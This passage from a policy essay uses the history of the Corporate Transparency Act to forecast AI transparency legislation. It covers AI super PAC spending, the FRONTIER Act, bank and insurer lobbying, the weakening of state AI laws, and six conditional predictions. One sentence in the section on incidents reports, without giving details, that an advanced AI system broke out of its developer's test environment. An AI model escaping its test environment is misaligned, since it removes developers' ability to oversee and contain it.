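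Leading the Future's largest expenditure was in a competitive South Carolina race, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

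White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs won the races that were never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. White argues that these groups get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that this fear has now diminished. That is plausible, but Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the same election, and many of these candidates would probably have lost with or without AI money. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though someone who opposes a data center in their town may have no opinion on safety frameworks.

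### Two Delaware companies

The super PAC Leading the Future has to name its donors and list whom it pays. Its Republican arm, American Mission, has reported paying $17.4 million since December 2025 to a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, has reported paying $21.3 million to another Delaware company, Lantern Production Consultants. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes these figures from The Intercept's investigation. Each company was supposedly paid for a wide range of work, including buying advertising time, producing advertisements and consulting.

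On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about AI industry-funded super PACs. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes two companies as shells that conceal which consultants, pollsters and advertisers the super PACs really use. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, suggested that some of the concealed firms may not want the public to know they work for the super PAC network, Leading the Future. The two companies were registered on the same day in 2025 and give mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Leading the Future has defended its methods as legal, and the allegations have not been proved.

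The money in this case flowed out of the super PACs, so the companies did not hide any donors. Even a public ownership register would have helped only a little, because it would have listed who owned Summit Ridge and Lantern, not whom they paid. Campaign finance law is supposed to make those recipients public, but the commission that enforces it doesn't currently have enough members to act on the complaint.

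## What the history predicts for AI transparency laws

The story of the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) suggests a forecast for AI transparency laws that rests on four claims:

1. The opponents of AI disclosure resemble the opponents of ownership disclosure.
2. A broad coalition, triggering events and a national security frame got the CTA passed.
3. AI campaigners can get the same things.
4. Enacting a law does not protect it from rollback.

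If all four claims are true, Congress will eventually pass an AI disclosure law with help from an unexpected business lobby, and a later administration will gut it. Good evidence supports the claim about rollback. The claim about the opponents is mostly wrong, which helps AI campaigners in some ways and hurts them in others.

### A few rich opponents

The CTA put a small cost on about 32 million companies, few of which could have hired a lobbyist. The state AI laws put their main duties on a handful of developers that each take in more than $500 million a year. On James Q. Wilson's grid, which sorts policies by who bears the costs and who benefits, the AI laws are entrepreneurial politics because a few firms bear the costs and the public benefits. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action fits the AI industry better than it fitted small business. A developer that helps defeat a law keeps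 a large share of the savings, so it has reason to spend its own money without waiting for a trade association.

Rich opponents get less sympathy, however. Opponents of the CTA could point to a family farm that had to file four reports, and the House voted 420 to 1 to give owners like that another year to file. Nobody can make the same case for a company with billions in revenue.

The AI industry is also divided in a way the companies covered by the CTA never were. The banks that campaigned for the CTA were exempt from it, and so were most of the Chamber of Commerce's bigger members. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed a California law that applies to it. OpenAI supported the Illinois law and published its own blueprint for a federal one on June 2, 2026 (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A developer that supports a law may be hoping to prevent a stricter one, a motive the banks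 did not have in 2016.

The biggest difference is that state AI laws already exist. From 2008 to 2016 the ownership bills died in committee, as most bills do, and companies stayed anonymous. When a federal AI bill dies, the laws of California, New York and Illinois remain in place. Opponents of AI disclosure therefore need a federal law, and in 2025 they twice failed to get Congress to override the states. AI trade groups now want Washington to take over from the states, whereas in 2008 the American Bar Association called federal ownership legislation premature and wanted to give the states time.

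### What else the ownership law needed

A coalition, events and framing explain only part of the CTA's passage. Just 25 House Republicans voted for the 2019 bill, even though the banks backed it. None of the scandals occurred in the two years before a committee first approved such a bill. Nobody can separate the effect of presenting the legislation as a security measure from the effect of the Treasury's support.

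The campaign also depended on a Democratic House, a rewritten bill, a Treasury that wanted the law, and a defense bill to attach it to. Britain's government had a majority in Parliament, so it didn't need such a coalition.

AI campaigners will also have a Democratic House from January 2027. But the executive branch is less friendly to them than the Treasury was to ownership disclosure in 2019. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, would have the Commerce Department run its scheme. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled doubts about AI safety concerns.

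A Democratic House may not start from that bill. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that the party's own framework would probably replace it. A Democratic bill might be stricter, but President Trump would be less likely to sign it.

### Events that arrive every few months

AI incidents come much faster than ownership scandals did. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the model's skill at finding software flaws had moved her to support a federal bill. According to Bullock, her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had been looking for a Democrat to work with for months. They published a draft in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That week an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's test environment. The launch release from Trahan's office included a statement calling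 the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

The AI bill was introduced about three months after Mythos, while a committee first approved an ownership bill more than three years after the Panama Papers. This comparison makes the AI bill's progress look faster than it is, since introducing a bill is much easier than getting it through a committee. The U.S. House of Representatives had sent the AI bill to two committees, and neither had reported it out by September. Thomas Birkland looks for an event's effects over two years, which for Mythos means until April 2028. Frequent incidents may keep the subject in the news until then, or people may get used to them.

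The White House, like the Treasury in 2016, responded with the powers it already had. It set up a voluntary review of new models, led by the National Security Agency. On June 12, the administration used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public, and that the company got no due process.

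The bank rule was clumsy and expensive, which created a lobby for the ownership register. Export controls could create a similar lobby for an AI law. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A developer worried about suddenly losing a product might accept audits in exchange for that protection, though no developer has publicly given this as a reason to support the bill.

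Obernolte and Trahan have also won supporters by changing the text, as the CTA's sponsors did. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far. The July bill preempts only state rules on the subjects it covers, and Public Knowledge now backs it, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. Bullock, who had called the draft "net-negative as written," praised the rewritten version as by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift."

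Bullock's praise appears in *What They're Saying*, another release from Lori Trahan's office, which quotes a dozen or so supporters, mostly policy institutes, safety groups, and companies or nonprofits that promote outside verification. None is a bank, insurer, AI developer or business that buys AI, so the bill's coalition resembles the one ownership campaigners had before 2016.

### Who could take the banks' part

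Banks helped the ownership campaign because regulators already made them find out who owned their corporate customers, and they expected a register to do part of that work. A similar ally for AI disclosure would need to be one with an expensive legal duty that better information from developers could make easier to meet, and with lobbyists whom Republicans trust.

Banks come closest. Their regulators expect them to manage the risks of the technology they buy, and much of it now contains AI models that the banks can't inspect. On July 22, 2026, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) told the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, that a single bank has little bargaining power with a few large AI vendors. They asked regulators to use their legal powers to promote transparency among AI suppliers, and suggested standard labels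 describing a model's data. The Bank Policy Institute is a lobby group whose predecessor endorsed the ownership bill in 2016.

The same day, the American Bankers Association asked for standardized model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model can do and where it fails (*ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board*, 2026). It said they would simplify banks' checks on their suppliers. The bankers' complaint is much like the one they made about company owners, that regulators hold them responsible for information that only others can give them.

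But the banks want different information than the AI transparency laws provide. A loan officer has little use for a plan to prevent a model from helping to build a biological weapon. Both bank groups warned regulators against overemphasizing extreme scenarios in cybersecurity. They also prefer voluntary measures, and in March they asked the government's standards institute for voluntary guidance on AI agents, ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reported. The label they proposed for agents would circulate under controls, so the public might not see it, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*.

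Some banks would also side with the industry on state laws. Lindsey Johnson, who writes for the Consumer Bankers Association, called for a single federal framework that overrides conflicting state laws (Johnson, in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*). Banks might back a federal disclosure bill that did this, and campaigners could offer them access to developers' documentation in return. BPI pointed approvingly to a Colorado law that, from January 2027, requires developers of some decision-making systems to give their business customers documentation on training data, known limitations and proper use. A similar clause in a frontier AI bill would give banks a reason to lobby for the bill, just as access to the register did.

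Insurers have a stronger financial interest, but they can more easily avoid the risk by excluding it from their policies. They can't see which models their customers run or how the customers control those models, so they can't price the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said insurers were moving very quickly to limit their exposure.

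One failure at a widely used developer could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not many simultaneous claims from the same error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

Insurers have less reason to lobby Congress than banks did, because they can stop covering AI, while banks had to keep asking who owned their corporate customers. A few insurers still cover AI. Beazley asks clients how they govern their AI before it covers them, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Coverage of this kind tops out at $25 million to $50 million. CSIS, a research institute, wants the government to collect reports of AI incidents and license independent verifiers, but it doesn't show that insurers are campaigning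 for either proposal. If more insurers start selling AI coverage, they will need incident data and may begin to ask for it.

Other businesses that buy AI are weaker candidates. CSIS notes that vendors cap their liability, which leaves customers with the remaining risk. Each customer would gain only a little from disclosure, so Olson's theory predicts that they will leave the lobbying to others. Many also depend on the developers and want early access to new models. In the ownership fight, brand owners joined only after long discussions with campaigners, and they had a specific enemy in counterfeiters.

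Security agencies could reassure Republicans about an AI bill, as the police and the Treasury did for the CTA. But they already get much of the information they want by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, tests unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Agencies with private access have less need for a public law, and if they did back one, they would probably want its filings kept confidential.

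The most likely business ally is therefore one of the developers that the law would cover. A company that already publishes detailed safety information has a reason to want its rivals to do the same. Bullock contrasts the frameworks of most large developers with that of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which describes its precautions in little detail and still satisfies California's law. But a campaign that relies on such a company can lose its support whenever the company's interests change, and people may suspect that the company wrote the law for its own benefit.

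### State laws can lose ground too

No federal official can exempt companies from a state AI law the way the Treasury exempted them from the CTA. But Colorado has weakened its own AI law without a court order. Its 2024 act covered AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC thought the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

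The lawsuits may not have been the main reason. The Colorado act applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI, so, like the CTA, it had a wide group of opponents, and Polis expressed reservations when he signed it. The three frontier laws cover far fewer companies. But New York's governor demanded changes to the RAISE Act, and the legislature agreed to rewrite it before it took effect, so a law that covers only rich companies is vulnerable too.

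Federal agencies have tried other ways to act without Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement under which federal policy would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is right, a legislature that expects years of litigation may soften its own law.

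Congress remains the main threat because a single federal statute could cancel all the state laws at once, however many there are. But state officials defend their own powers whatever they think of AI. On June 16, 2026, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption from Obernolte and Trahan's draft, Axios reported. No comparable group of public officials defended the CTA until 20 attorneys general sued in 2026.

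### Three other disclosure laws

A forecast based on one law is weak, because the CTA may have been unlucky or badly written. Three other federal disclosure laws that business groups fought offer a partial check.

The Toxics Release Inventory has done best. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the next year a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1986 Congress required factories to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the first release lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. Reported releases fell by more than 40 percent over about a decade, although factories supplied the figures themselves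 and actual releases may have fallen by less. In 2006 the EPA let many factories give less detail. Twelve states sued, and Congress reversed the change in a 2009 spending bill. Because the data were public, newspapers, local groups and state officials all stood to lose information they could use.

The conflict-minerals rule survived in a weaker form. The Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010 required companies listed on American stock exchanges to investigate whether certain minerals in their products, such as tin and gold, came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups profited from mining. Business groups sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that making a company say its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated the company's freedom of speech. In 2017 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would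 not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the report. About 1,000 companies a year kept filing, but in 2024 the Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the region. AI developers could bring a similar free-speech case, which would be strongest against duties to publish judgments about catastrophic risk. It would be weaker against a duty to report the theft of a model's weights, because that is a factual report, like one listing pounds of chemicals.

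Another clause of the same act required oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments, so that citizens could see where the money went. The SEC wrote a rule in 2012, but a judge threw it out the next year after the American Petroleum Institute sued. The SEC wrote another in 2016. Congress canceled it in February 2017, weeks after Republicans added the presidency to their control of both houses, using a law that lets it overturn recent regulations by a simple majority. Because the act still required a rule, the SEC adopted a third, looser one in December 2020, and companies filed their first reports in 2024, fourteen years after the act passed. Some large oil companies had already been publishing similar figures for years under European rules. The statute preserved the American requirement, but opponents could delay it by winning at any one of several stages.

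In all these cases, opponents mostly left the statute alone and attacked the rules that implemented it. The sample is small, and many other disclosure laws passed quietly and caused no trouble. Still, the laws in these cases differ in a way that helps explain why some did better.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure systems and argued that many decay because the burden is concentrated on the companies that have to disclose, while the people who might use the information are scattered. A system lasts and improves when people use the information in routine decisions, when organized groups represent those users, or when some of the disclosing companies gain from better disclosure. Company accounts are the best example. Investors, lenders and analysts use them every day, and Congress made the requirements stricter after the Enron scandal.

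The toxics inventory had organized users, but the police and banks, the CTA's main intended users, mostly never got access. The payments rule had campaigners abroad and in Washington but few Americans who routinely used the figures. The theory doesn't explain every case. The European Union, where no single official could cancel the ownership reporting duty, kept it while cutting off many users of the data.

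AI disclosure doesn't yet have many routine users. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws that make developers describe their training data. The facts companies must disclose often don't serve lawmakers' stated purpose. Regulators can't easily check those facts, because testing a finished model won't reveal whether people agreed to the use of their data. And disclosure may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

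Safety frameworks have similar problems, as xAI's thin one shows. An outsider also can't tell from a published summary whether a developer ran its tests well. Illinois will require audits, but Bullock points out that developers will choose and pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete by being undemanding unless regulators set standards, and Illinois gave nobody clear authority to set them.

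Disclosure could still work through a few well-informed readers. Most people will never read a safety framework, just as few read a company's accounts, but a rival developer, a safety researcher or a bank choosing a supplier can read one closely and act on it. These readers are also the most likely to defend the law, so a law that makes developers publish facts they can compare may last longer than one that lets each company write a free-form statement.

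### Six predictions

The predictions below are conditional because much depends on what Congress does after January 2027. Several of them can be checked by January 3, 2029, when the next Congress ends.

1. If Congress passes a disclosure law for frontier developers by January 2029, at least one of the companies it covers will have endorsed the bill, and no bank or insurance lobby will have led the campaign. The CTA's sponsors needed organized business support to get a hearing from Republican senators, and an AI bill will need either Republican votes or the president's signature. So far the only businesses to have endorsed mandatory frontier disclosure are developers themselves. The prediction fails if Congress passes a law over the developers' united opposition, or if a group such as BPI takes the lead. An early sign of the latter would be a letter from BPI to the sponsors of a frontier bill,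 like the one its predecessor sent to the ownership bill's sponsors in 2016.

2. If such a law passes, it will pass inside a larger bill. The CTA went through in a defense bill, the toxics inventory in a bill to renew the government's program for cleaning up toxic waste, and the other two disclosure rules in a financial reform act. A disclosure measure seldom matters enough to congressional leaders to earn its own time in the Senate. A separate AI disclosure act signed by January 2029 would show that AI is different, which is possible, since voters already pay it more attention than they ever paid to company ownership. Putting the measure in a larger bill would have a cost, as the CTA's supporters found when most of the members who had voted for it felt no attachment to it.

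3. If a federal law cancels the state laws on the day it passes, its own audits will not be working a year later. FinCEN had one year to write the CTA's main rule and took nine months longer, and the payments rule took fourteen years to produce a report. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers, but it would also need a new Commerce Department official and a new market of verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects that preemption would start immediately while that market would take years to set up. The prediction fails if a licensed verifier has completed an assessment within a year of enactment. In November Trahan proposed a way to avoid much of the gap, which she called "floor preemption." States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, so Illinois could presumably continue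 its audits. Broadband Breakfast notes that somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

4. If a federal law lets one official shrink its coverage, an administration that dislikes the law will use that power during its first term in charge of it. The Treasury took two months to do so with the CTA, the SEC's staff relaxed the conflict-minerals rule within three months of a change of president, and the EPA took almost six years to loosen the toxics inventory. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. Because the act would also bar states from imposing similar duties, a developer that dropped out of the federal law might not come under any state's law either. New York's ownership law failed in a related way when it inherited the federal exemption. If Congress passes the bill in 2027, unchanged thresholds in January 2029 would count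 against the prediction. This is the least certain of the six, since exempting a few famous companies would look more like a favor than exempting millions of small ones. Congress could reduce the risk by letting state laws apply again to any developer that an official exempts.

5. If state AI laws lose ground, judges will cut back the public filings and politicians will cut back the confidential ones. In the conflict-minerals case, judges struck down a public statement and left the duty to file. The European Court of Justice did much the same with ownership registers. When the Treasury ended most reporting under the CTA, on the other hand, journalists and business users had no access to lose, while the EPA's cuts to a public inventory provoked a lawsuit and a reversal. By January 2030 California's law will be four years old and the other two will be three. The prediction fails if a legislature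 drops the published safety frameworks but keeps the confidential reports, or if a judge strikes down a confidential report and leaves the frameworks in place. Campaigners who want filings to last have a reason to make them public but limit them to facts.

6. If supporters can't show by the end of 2027 that somebody used the filings, opponents will have an easier time with the next attempt at preemption. The CTA had been in force for over a year when the Treasury wrote its exemption, and nobody outside the government could point to a case that the register had solved. Open Ownership had advised businesses and campaigners in 2023 to keep working after the law passed, by helping to review the rules, consulting the people who would use the data and pressing for checks on its accuracy. For AI laws, useful evidence would include a regulator who caught a company breaking its own framework, or a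 bank that rejected a model because of what its developer disclosed. California's yearly summaries of incidents, the first of which is due in 2027, won't name the companies, so they can show that developers are reporting but not much about whether the reports changed anything. The prediction fails if nobody documents any use by then and Congress still leaves the state laws alone, or protects the stronger ones, through January 2029. Researchers could start collecting the evidence now, by recording what each framework promises and checking it against what the developer publishes with its next model.
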